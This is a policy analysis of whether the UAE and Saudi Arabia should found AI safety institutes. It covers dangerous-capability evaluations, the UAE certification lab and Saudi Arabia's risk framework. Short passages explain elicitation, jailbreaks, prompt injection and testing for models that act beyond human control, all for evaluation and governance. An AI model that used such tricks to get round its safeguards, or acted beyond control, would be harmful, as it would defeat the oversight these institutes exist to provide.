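# Arguments for and against a dedicated Gulf AI safety institute

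## What AI safety institutes do, and who builds and oversees AI in the Gulf

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models for serious risks and develops methods for doing so. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and by 2026 ten jurisdictions belonged to an international network of such bodies. The British and American governments have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names but kept model testing in their mandates. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have no such institute, although both build their own AI models, host large computing sites and use AI across government. Whether either should found one or leave the work to existing authorities depends first on what an institute does and who in each country already does similar work.

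### What counts as an AI safety institute

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) give the fullest description of AI safety institutes in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a policy brief on the British, American and Japanese institutes. They found that all three focus on the safety of advanced AI, belong to government and have technical specialists at their core. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) defines them more briefly as "safety-focused, state-backed, technocratic, domestic institutions", but takes this definition from a then-forthcoming version of the same brief. The definition is therefore based largely on one team's account of three young organisations, and it describes what governments had built by 2024 more than what an institute has to be.

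"Safety" here has the narrow sense that Araujo and colleagues take from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The declaration links safety to the most capable general-purpose models, and to the danger that people deliberately misuse them or that their makers fail to control them. Bias in a hiring tool can also do harm, but on this view the agency that already oversees employment is better placed to deal with it.

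Government status mainly helps an institute gain access. A company that turns away a state tester risks compulsory rules later, and other agencies can share sensitive information with a state body that they would not give a university or charity. Yet none of the three institutes had regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a small expert body that grants no licences and imposes no fines attracts less bureaucracy and political conflict. But it also makes the institutes depend on developers' goodwill. When the brief appeared in October 2024, only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations, so there was little evidence of how the arrangement would work if a developer disliked a result.

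AI safety institutes work on evaluation, research, standards and international exchange. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards work, and Araujo and colleagues consider evaluation central to the rest of an institute's work. Institutes develop these tests through research. The UK institute, for example, has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and has studied "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.

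Standards turn such findings into guidance for others. The US institute's 2024 draft on misuse covered how a developer might set risk thresholds and guard a model against theft. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues for more of this work. The main international standards bodies usually revise a standard only every five years and keep most of their texts behind a paywall, which is a poor fit for a fast-moving field. Institutes also exchange information through arrangements ranging from bilateral agreements to the international network.

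An institute does not have to do all of this work in full. Japan announced that its institute would do no research and development of its own and would use evaluations from partners abroad. Araujo and colleagues expected the EU and Canada to rely in a similar way on work from Britain and the United States.

Certification is a separate, narrower task. A certifier confirms that a system meets a list of requirements, while an evaluator tries to find out what the system can do, including things nobody thought to list.

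### One evaluation, step by step

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help with grave harm, for example by helping someone with little training break into a company's network. Choosing to test for cyberattacks rather than other risks is already a policy decision. The UK institute's early programme covered cyberattacks, expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, models that act on their own in ways people might find hard to control, and "jailbreaks", users' tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

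The testers next turn the broad worry into tasks with checkable results. They might build a practice network, plant known weaknesses in it and hide a file for the model to retrieve. They should also decide in advance what score would be alarming and who would then have to act, because much of an evaluation's practical value comes from linking its results to action.

Then they need the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a tester can examine it without the developer's permission. With a closed model, testers can buy ordinary access after release, but an earlier look requires pre-deployment access, which only the developer can grant. The version matters as much as the date. A commercial model will often refuse to help with an attack, and a refusal is evidence about the safeguard, not about the skill underneath it. Developers therefore frequently give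 the US center models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the center's parent agency.)

Once testers have access to a model, they try to draw out its full ability, which specialists call elicitation. A single question typed into a chat window understates what a determined attacker could get. Testers give the model a command line and other tools, rewrite the instructions, allow more time and sometimes train it further on similar problems. They also let it try again. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. One institute could therefore report 10% and another 65% for the same model on the same task. The higher figure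 is relevant if an attacker can retry unnoticed, and the lower if the first failure raises an alarm. A low score is also weaker evidence of a model's ability than a high one, because the testers may not have tried hard enough.

Even when the result is clear, as when a model either retrieves the file or fails to, a score based on few tasks is imprecise. A model that solves 20 of 50 tasks scores 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 54%, so a rival that scores 50% might be no better. The score also needs a comparison, because even a high-scoring model adds little danger if novices with a search engine do just as well. In biology, testers can hardly let anyone carry out the harmful act, so experts may have to grade written answers instead, and their judgement adds another source of error.

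The last step is the report, and who receives it varies. Under the US agreements, developers can choose to use the findings to improve their products, and evaluators from across government give feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. A public version may have to leave out details that would help an attacker. Without a public version, outsiders cannot check the method or learn that a model did badly.

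### Legal powers and voluntary agreements

Most AI safety institutes test models with the developer's consent. The clearest exception is the EU AI Office, which regulates the AI market across the European Union and has a unit for AI safety. The Office is part of the European Commission, which has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute has no comparable power. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. Its mandate is to evaluate advanced models, research ways to make them safer and work with other governments. It depends on arrangements with companies for access to their models. At the 2023 summit, leading developers agreed to let governments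 test new models before release, and in 2025 the British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The US AI Safety Institute began under a 2023 executive order and launched its first partnerships with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. According to a summary at the time by SSTI, an American innovation-policy organisation, its new instructions were to act as industry's main point of contact in government, help develop voluntary standards and make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators.

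In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering testing before and after release, including in classified settings. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda. The center has also published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models can be tested without such an agreement because they are open-weight.

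The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it still serves as a contact point for industry and facilitates tests. But the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the center's staff had also come to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money.

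The account of the reporting line rests on anonymous testimony, but outsiders can see that publication has halted, and Congress began asking about the halt in August. Similarly, the White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A government that copies the American design would get an institute with good access to models but very little to stop the next administration from silencing it.

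Other governments are still adopting the idea. Germany announced in June 2026 that it was working on an institute to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced models, according to Sky News Arabia's *معهد جديد في ألمانيا لمواجهة مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

### The international network

The institutes have met since November 2024 as a network, first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025), and the UK became coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, officials said the new name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

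Its work is technical and rather modest. Members compare methods and try to agree on how to measure what advanced models can do, so that a result from one country is meaningful in another. The example of repeated attempts shows why this matters. In 2025 they held workshops with researchers and companies in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The AI Security Institute described the aim as building consensus on evaluation. In 2026 they met again in Seoul, alongside another large conference. Membership gives an institute no legal power over developers.

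The AI Security Institute (2026) lists the network's ten members as the UK, the US, Canada, France, the EU, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. None is a Gulf state. Kenya's membership suggests that a country can join without having a leading AI developer, but the other requirements are less clear. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues warned that the network might struggle to agree on membership criteria, and that countries left out might feel unfairly treated.

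### Who builds and who oversees AI in the two states

In the UAE, four bodies matter most for the question of a testing institute:

- The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate university in Abu Dhabi, trains general-purpose models, among them the K2 series, at its Institute of Foundation Models.
- G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, builds data centres and AI models. In July 2026 it joined an industry alliance on open and secure AI that the chipmaker Nvidia had started, as Combs reported in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (2026).
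- The Technology Innovation Institute, the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, builds the Falcon models. It released three more models in October 2026, including one for Emirati language and culture, according to Al-Ittihad's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق «فالكون إماراتي» ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026).
- The Cyber Security Council oversees the security of AI systems, for which it wrote *The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, and in May 2026 it announced a national testing and certification lab with Cisco and Open Innovation AI (2026).

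Saudi Arabia's list is shorter:

- HUMAIN, a state-owned company that launched in 2025, builds data centres and develops the Arabic-language ALLAM models.
- The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) leads national policy on data and AI, and in July 2026 it issued a risk management framework for public and private users, the subject of Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026).

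The UAE also reorganised its oversight in April 2026, when the government gave a Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development the job of reviewing federal policies and legislation and monitoring federal performance. The change is part of a two-year plan to move government operations to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, as described in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*.

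In June the government merged three offices into an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which reports directly to the Cabinet. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, chairs it. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, its functions include the national AI strategy, proposals for legislation, government data, standards for managing AI, and compliance across federal bodies. The listed functions do not include testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities. A testing unit could fit within the authority's mandate, which includes research and technical advice, but the authority must also speed up the government's use of AI.

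The nearest Saudi counterpart is the UNESCO-sponsored International Center for AI Research and Ethics in Riyadh. The Saudi Cabinet approved its statute in August 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research*, 2026), and SDAIA's president said the authority was working closely with the centre. The centre could take up model testing, but its name and sponsorship suggest a different task.

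As of 5 December 2026, English and Arabic news coverage contained no sign that the UAE had founded or announced an AI safety institute. English coverage contained no sign of one in Saudi Arabia either, though the country may have announced one only in Arabic. Neither state was a member of the international network.

The UAE has nonetheless been active in AI safety diplomacy. In November 2026 alone, it joined a French declaration on protecting children from AI, at a forum that included a call never to expose children to untested models (The National, *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children*, 2026). It sent a minister of state, Noura Al Kaabi, to an AI safety summit in Barbados (Al-Ittihad, *نورة الكعبي تشارك في قمة بريدجتاون الخاصة بسلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في بربادوس*, 2026). It also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse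 of sensitive AI technology. The other signatories include Qatar and six members of the testing network, but not Saudi Arabia (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

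## The case for founding a national institute

The main published argument for an AI safety institute in the Gulf concerns the UAE. It appears in *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative*, a July 2025 policy brief from the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG), a Dubai school that trains officials and studies public policy. Nobody seems to have published a Saudi counterpart, at least in English.

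### The MBRSG brief

The UAE has money, foreign partners and growing AI infrastructure, but MBRSG thinks it has not yet turned them into leadership in AI security. Two months before the brief came out, the UAE and the US had agreed on a technology partnership. MBRSG puts the agreed investment at $150 billion and says the UAE gets advanced chips in exchange for binding commitments to prevent their diversion to people the US has not approved. MBRSG argues that a country hosting so much computing power has to secure it and could also shape the rules that others follow.

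The proposed institute would research the security of advanced AI, develop ways to verify how people use it, and coordinate with other countries. Evaluation is not listed separately, though research and verification could both include it. The school's published summary gives no organisational structure, staff numbers or budget, so the institute could be a team of twenty inside a ministry or a large new agency.

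The case rests on seven premises, and they are not all of the same kind:

1. The UAE is becoming a major host of AI computing. This is a fact about what is under construction and a forecast about the rest.
2. The UAE has strong cybersecurity skills. There is some factual basis for this, but "world-class" is the school's own judgement, and it is a forecast that the skills will carry over to testing AI.
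3. Competing AI powers trust the UAE. This was debatable in 2025 and is now mostly a hope.
4. The state invests in AI on a huge scale, through G42 and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. This is a fact.
5. The partnership obliges the UAE to protect American technology. This is also a fact, but it is an inference that an institute would help.
6. AI is advancing so fast that little time remains to build governance around it. This is a forecast.
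7. An institute would make the UAE a global hub for AI safety standards. This is a hope.

The facts here concern what the UAE owns or has signed, so the case for an institute also depends on some of the forecasts and hopes.

MBRSG wants the institute to protect "$1 trillion investments in next-generation technologies". The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives a similar figure, over $1 trillion, for all Emirati direct investment in the US, including aviation, metals and energy. If MBRSG means the same money, a model-testing body in Abu Dhabi would do nothing to protect much of it.

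The other number is the "nearly half the world's population" that Emirati data centres could serve. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) similarly claims that nearly half of humanity lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, close enough for services with little delay. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so a signal needs at least 32 milliseconds to travel that far and back. The figure is based on distance and doesn't measure how many of those people the chips could serve at once.

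### Cybersecurity skill, trust and money

Of the three advantages MBRSG claims for the UAE, cybersecurity is the closest to an institute's work. Testing a model's skill at cyberattacks requires much of the same knowledge as defending real networks. The UAE has begun to apply that knowledge to AI through the Cyber Security Council's national lab, which is meant to assess models and autonomous agents before government and business deploy them, according to Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience*. But institutes also test for biological and other risks, and expertise in defending networks does not qualify someone to judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen is correct.

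The claim about trust has become much less convincing. It was attractive because, if American and Chinese developers both gave Emirati testers access, the institute could compare unreleased models that no other government sees side by side. But there were already reasons to doubt it in 2025. Reuters reported in *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* that the UAE's ties to China had limited its access to American chips under President Biden. According to the White House, the 2025 deal also committed the UAE to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the US.

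Since then the UAE has openly taken a side. In January 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, computing and critical minerals. "We are not hedging," says Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, in the embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

*Notes from the UAE* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation's account of a visit sponsored by the UAE's embassy, points out that the UAE remains one of China's major trading partners. But trade requires much less trust than pre-deployment access. A Chinese company that gave an Emirati agency an unreleased model would have to believe that nothing about it would reach Washington. American companies would have the same worry about Beijing. The institute could still test Chinese open-weight models, as anyone can.

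The remaining advantage is state investment, which shows that the UAE could pay for an institute. There was little doubt of this, because a team of testers costs very little compared with a data centre. The investment also gives the government a financial stake in the developers that the institute would have to test.

### The US partnership and the July 2026 rule

MBRSG's premise about American ties has held up much better. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, which outlines the partnership, announced a one-gigawatt data centre, part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The site would have to meet "robust US security standards", and a joint working group would monitor progress.

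The companion announcement from the US Department of Commerce reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. It also promised stricter "know-your-customer" checks on who rents the machines. The working group's agenda includes export controls, investment screening and other technology protections, according to UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*.

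The ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, and the UAE Embassy expects the campus's first 500 megawatts to come online in 2026.

On 10 July 2026 the US went further and eased export controls on the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls sensitive exports, removed the UAE from two country groups that face extra restrictions, one for chemical and biological items and the other for missile technology. It moved the UAE into Group A:5, whose members can receive many controlled goods without an individual licence.

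The UAE is the only member of that group outside the multilateral export-control regimes, as Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February. It also cited trade, investment and the UAE's own export controls. It did not list testing AI models for dangerous capabilities as a reason.

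For AI chips the change is narrower than the new status suggests. The rule "does not generally ease" exports of advanced computing items, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's analysis. An exporter still needs a licence unless the final recipient and every user are on an approved list. The Federal Register text names three kinds of approved recipient:

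- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives further notice. To keep it they must become American companies by then or apply again.
- Eight American companies, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with their subsidiaries.

Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define what it means for G42 to "become" an American company. Freifeld reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren objected on the day of the announcement, citing an Emirati royal's purchase of 49% of a Trump family crypto company and reported concerns that technology could reach China. A later administration could withdraw the favourable treatment.

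The rule's approval for government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations, or to the government's contractors and grantees. A UAE institute inside a ministry or federal authority could therefore probably import advanced chips without a licence, while one inside a state-owned company or funded by government grants could not count on doing so. This is a modest practical argument for making the institute a government body, and it did not exist when MBRSG published its brief.

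### Does chip security require model testing?

MBRSG argues that an institute would fit the UAE's security obligations under the partnership. Those obligations mostly concern chips. G42 keeps its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which has access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and separation from other systems, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*.

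G42 also plans to track the use of its computing clusters cryptographically to verify where a workload came from and whether the user was authorised. The UAE Embassy says a related pilot gives American partners a live view of how the UAE uses the chips.

Such controls establish who is using the hardware and whether they are allowed to, but not what the resulting model can do. An approved customer could rent a cluster for a month and train a model that is very good at breaking into company networks, with every log entry in order. An evaluator could measure that skill precisely without learning where the chips are. The two jobs also need different staff, since the controls require specialists in hardware security and export compliance, while evaluation requires people who can draw out a model's full ability.

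Neither the Commerce Department's two announcements nor the July 2026 rule closes this gap by requiring model testing. The closest thing to such a requirement is an April 2024 assurance agreement, which accompanied Microsoft's $1.5 billion partnership with G42 and includes binding standards on "responsible AI", according to the UAE Embassy. Those standards might involve testing, but the embassy gives no details.

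Chip security and model testing do overlap in places, however. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several things that outsiders can verify now or could verify soon, including the amount and location of computing power and whether a developer has followed its safety evaluation protocols. A secure record of what runs on a cluster might confirm, for example, that a company is running the version of a model that testers examined. This is probably the best reading of MBRSG's "verification mechanisms", and the UAE could contribute because G42 is already building part of the equipment.

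Evaluations also matter for protecting models from theft. A data centre that runs a closed model holds a copy of its parameters, and how well it should guard them depends on what a thief could do with the model, which only an evaluation can show. But the UAE might get the results from the developer or the American testing center. Its security duties are therefore a good reason to obtain and understand evaluations, but a much weaker reason to run its own.

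### What would an institute be worth?

In May 2025, two months before the MBRSG brief, a researcher lobbying for a UAE institute tried to put a dollar value on the effort in an online forum post. The researcher planned to spend two or three days on it that month.

The calculation assumed that even a very successful campaign would raise the chance of the UAE starting an institute before 2026 by at most 2 percentage points. It also assumed that the institute would receive between 1% and 5% of a national AI budget of roughly $2 billion, most likely 2%, or $40 million. The value of the campaign was then

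0.02 × 0.02 × $2,000,000,000 = $800,000.

The researcher called this a maximum, but it uses the most likely budget share instead of the highest. At a 5% share, the result would be $2 million. Another user asked whether "2%" meant percentage points or a relative increase. From a starting chance of 20%, a relative increase of 2% would add only 0.4 points and reduce the value to $160,000. The researcher confirmed that the figure was in percentage points but said the starting chance was extremely uncertain.

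The immediate question was whether to spend about $2,600 on two tickets to a one-day conference on AI governance. The researcher's father thought that attending would be less than 0.01% of the work of getting an institute founded, which made it worth at most $80. The researcher thought it might be as much as 3.25%, which would make it worth up to $26,000. Their guesses differed by a factor of 325, and the calculation gave no way to tell which was closer to the truth. The organisers eventually waived the fee.

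Another reply raised a more basic objection, that the calculation should use the institute's benefit instead of its budget, which is a cost. Under the researcher's formula, an institute that doubled everyone's salary would count as twice as valuable. If B is the benefit and C the cost, the campaign is worth 0.02 × (B − C), so an institute that costs $40 million and does $40 million of good adds nothing.

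Suppose, using invented figures, that the institute had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of preventing a cyberattack that would cost $100 billion. Its expected annual benefit would be $100 million, and a campaign that raised the chance of founding it by 2 points would be worth $1.2 million for each year the institute ran. If the institute only repeated British tests and found nothing new, the campaign would have a negative value. The reply also allowed for the possibility that an institute might be worth less than it costs to run.

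The $800,000 figure is of little help in deciding whether to found an institute. The researcher could defend using a budget as a rough measure of benefit if a government spends about what it thinks an institute is worth. But the budget would then reflect the government's opinion, which the lobbying was supposed to change. The benefit depends on what Emirati testers would discover that nobody else would, and neither the forum post nor MBRSG's summary estimates that.

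No institute had appeared by 2026, but this is weak evidence about the estimate, because a 2-point increase would usually leave the outcome unchanged. A commenter on a forum copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Trump Administration Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, probably the same researcher, reported speaking briefly in Abu Dhabi with a few ministries' chief AI officers and did not plan to continue the lobbying.

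The forum post also mentioned a ten-page draft memo written with MBRSG faculty. The memo may have been an early version of the July brief, but this is unconfirmed because MBRSG's page for the brief names no authors.

### Diplomatic standing

MBRSG also hopes that an institute would let the UAE help write international standards. This fits official policy, since the government's *The UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy* says the UAE "aims to lead global efforts in AI governance". The argument has become stronger since 2025 because the UAE has publicly asked for model testing.

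In September 2026 Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and to make sure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They also want UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

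The list of 21 September had signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. It included Bahrain but not Saudi Arabia. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave a count of 21 countries a day later. The statement stayed open for endorsement, so Saudi Arabia may have joined since.

The UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. The US, the UK, Japan, South Korea, India and Israel also signed it, as Combs reported, but none of them was on the September list. Only Australia, Singapore and the UAE appear on both, and the UAE is the only one of the three outside the international testing network. It has promised Washington to protect the technology and joined others in asking for tests of it, but it has no technical body of its own that could discuss how to run them.

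An institute would give the UAE something to contribute to those discussions. If governments do agree on capability thresholds, someone will have to test whether a model has crossed one, and states with their own testers will find it easier to question the results. *Risks from Advanced AI and How to Govern Them* (2026), from the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS Research & Advisory, recommends risk-based national rules with thresholds and prohibited uses, which would create a similar need. Its summary does not propose an institute, however, and some thresholds, such as a limit on the computing power used in training, need no evaluation.

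The argument from standing has two difficulties. The September statement calls for access to trusted evaluation, which a country can have without doing the evaluation itself. And the UAE gained its standing, including its place on three international declarations in autumn 2026, without an institute. An institute could add influence over technical questions, such as how many attempts a model should get at a task. That influence would depend on the quality of its work, and a weak institute could embarrass its founders.

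### A Saudi version

Any case for a Saudi institute has to be inferred from the Emirati case and the kingdom's own circumstances. The nearest published argument is in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET treats the Saudi and Emirati AI projects together and warns that, without effective governance and continued American leverage, such projects could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned". That gives Washington a reason to attach conditions to its exports, but it is not a proposal for a Saudi testing institute.

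The state investment argument carries over most easily to Saudi Arabia, since HUMAIN builds both data centres and models. The cybersecurity argument would need Saudi evidence, because MBRSG's claims are about Emirati capabilities.

Saudi Arabia has more to gain in its relations with the US. It is not in Group A:5, as Freifeld noted, and Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington offers comparable treatment to other Gulf states. If so, American officials will look at who uses the chips and how well recipients have complied with export controls. An institute that tests models for dangerous capabilities would not answer those questions, though it could arguably help Riyadh show that it is a responsible host. If Saudi Arabia wants better access to chips, it would do better to spend first on tracking hardware and checking customers.

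Saudi Arabia might have a slightly stronger claim than the UAE to be trusted by rival powers, since it did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. Still, its absence from an American-led declaration is poor evidence that Chinese developers would give a Saudi institute their unreleased models.

The diplomatic argument for an institute is different for Saudi Arabia than for the UAE. The UAE has publicly asked for mandatory testing, so by founding an institute it would be acting on its own request. Saudi Arabia had made no such request when the September statement appeared, so an institute would be a new commitment. It could therefore be a stronger signal, particularly if the institute published results and took part in joint testing, in which several institutes run agreed evaluations on the same model and compare results. The kingdom could also seek influence through the UNESCO-sponsored centre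 in Riyadh, which already has an international role and would not have to test anything.

The best Saudi argument may therefore be a domestic one that draws little on MBRSG. Few of the organisations SDAIA's risk framework covers could test a powerful model for dangerous capabilities themselves. A national institute could run the tests once on behalf of them all. Whether that would justify a new body depends on how much risk there is in the models Saudi Arabia builds and uses, and on whether foreign testers would miss it.

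## The case for building on bodies that already exist

A country can do the work of an AI safety institute without creating a separate agency. Britain, the US and the EU all placed their AI safety teams inside larger government organisations, which already had lawyers, computers and a budget. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could do the same, since both have bodies that do related work.

Supporters of this view can also argue that a new institute would make things worse. It would spend its first year or two hiring and settling who does what, and ministries would then receive advice on AI from yet another agency. The British institute depends on companies' cooperation, but an existing certifier could have more power because a government can refuse to buy AI systems that its certifier has not tested.

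### The UAE's test lab

The best support for this view is the UAE's National AI Test and Validation Lab, which the Cyber Security Council governs and hosts in Abu Dhabi. The lab was announced in May 2026, but the idea dates back to at least April 2025, when Open Innovation AI (2025), an Emirati software company, described a partnership with the Council that included security testing labs. The lab was already operating by the day of its launch, according to the partners' joint statement (Open Innovation AI, 2026).

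Private companies supply the tools. Cisco provides the network and a product called AI Defense, while Open Innovation AI provides its own security software and the system that assigns jobs to the lab's Nvidia chips. The two security products automate red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The lab assesses six areas:

- robustness and safety of the model;
- resistance to attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the system reads;
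- leaks of private data;
- integrity of the supply chain, including whether anyone has tampered with the model's parameters;
- risks from the tools that an agent can use;
- compliance with Emirati rules on AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity.

The lab also checks systems against international standards. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives voluntary guidance on much the same subject. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and the OWASP frameworks list common weaknesses in language models and agents. All four help show whether an organisation runs its AI responsibly and whether the system can withstand attack, but they do not measure how much a model could help someone attack a third party.

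Systems that pass receive a national certification mark. The lab is open to government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure, private companies, and Emirati developers who want to show that a product meets national requirements before launching it. The launch statement does not specify a pass mark, test methods, staff numbers, or whether certification will ever be compulsory. The share of systems that fail would be particularly useful to know, because certification gives buyers little information if nearly every system passes.

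The lab's planned volume means that most of its testing must be automatic. The lab aimed to reach tens of thousands of agents a year within months, and Open Innovation AI's chief executive expects it to analyse "tens to hundreds of thousands". At 30,000 agents a year and 250 working days, it would have to finish 120 a day. Fifty full-time assessors could then spend a little over three hours on each agent, or 20 minutes at 300,000 a year. Automatic testing works well for known attacks, which software can repeat thousands of times, but much less well for finding capabilities that take skilled people weeks to draw out.

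### Saudi Arabia's risk framework and ethics centre

Saudi Arabia's main instrument is its National AI Risk Management Framework, a method for managing risk. SDAIA published it in April 2026, according to *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, an analysis by the law firm Gowling WLG. The formal announcement came on 14 July, according to LexisNexis' *Saudi Arabia national AI risk management framework launched*.

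The framework has seven principles: fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. It also sorts risks into seven types:

- bias, discrimination and harm;
- privacy and security;
- misinformation;
- harmful use;
- human-machine interaction, such as relying too much on a system;
- social, economic and environmental effects;
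- safety and limitations, which includes systems doing things that nobody intended.

"Harmful use" is the closest to an AI safety institute's concerns, since it covers people who deliberately use AI for cyberattacks, fraud or spying.

The framework covers every public and private organisation in the kingdom, but it is closer to official guidance than to binding regulation. Gowling WLG calls it a governance tool that sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models, and the firm mentions no penalties for ignoring it. The firm does expect structured checks on how organisations govern AI risk, and it thinks the framework's accountability principles will probably influence future enforcement. Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that SDAIA has begun to promote the framework, at a forum for more than 150 specialists from 45 organisations.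 A new institute would need years to build that kind of audience.

Organisations describe their system, list its risks, rate them, decide how to treat them and keep monitoring. They rate each risk by scoring its likelihood and impact from 1 to 4 and multiplying the two scores. A likelihood below 1% a year scores 1, 1–10% scores 2, 10–50% scores 3, and anything higher scores 4. A product of 1 or 2 is low risk, 3 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high, and 16 catastrophic.

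This is a sensible way to rank everyday failures, but it handles grave, improbable events badly, and AI safety institutes mostly study those events. A catastrophe with a likelihood just under 1% a year scores 4 (1 × 4), the same as a trivial fault that is almost certain to happen. A threat to public safety would reach the top band only if it were at least 50% likely to happen within a year.

The ratings also need evidence. Organisations judge likelihood from how widely they use the system, how strong its safeguards are, how easily things could go wrong and whether similar problems have happened before. If nobody has tested how well a new model can carry out cyberattacks, a ministry has to guess. The framework therefore increases the need for evaluations but doesn't make anyone responsible for them.

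The International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) might seem a candidate for that job. Its statute gives it legal personality and financial and administrative independence, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Publishes Statute for Riyadh-Based ICAIRE AI Center*. The centre can give technical advice, publish technical reports, charge fees and sign agreements with foreign organisations. A testing institute would need most of these powers.

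So far, however, ICAIRE has done other kinds of work, including a programme for women in AI, an international AI olympiad, a multilingual dictionary of AI terms and workshops on ethics, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute* describes the approval as a procedural step and the centre as an exercise in soft power. The centre's activities are meant to cover all UNESCO member states, which would make it an awkward place to keep sensitive findings about how to break into networks.

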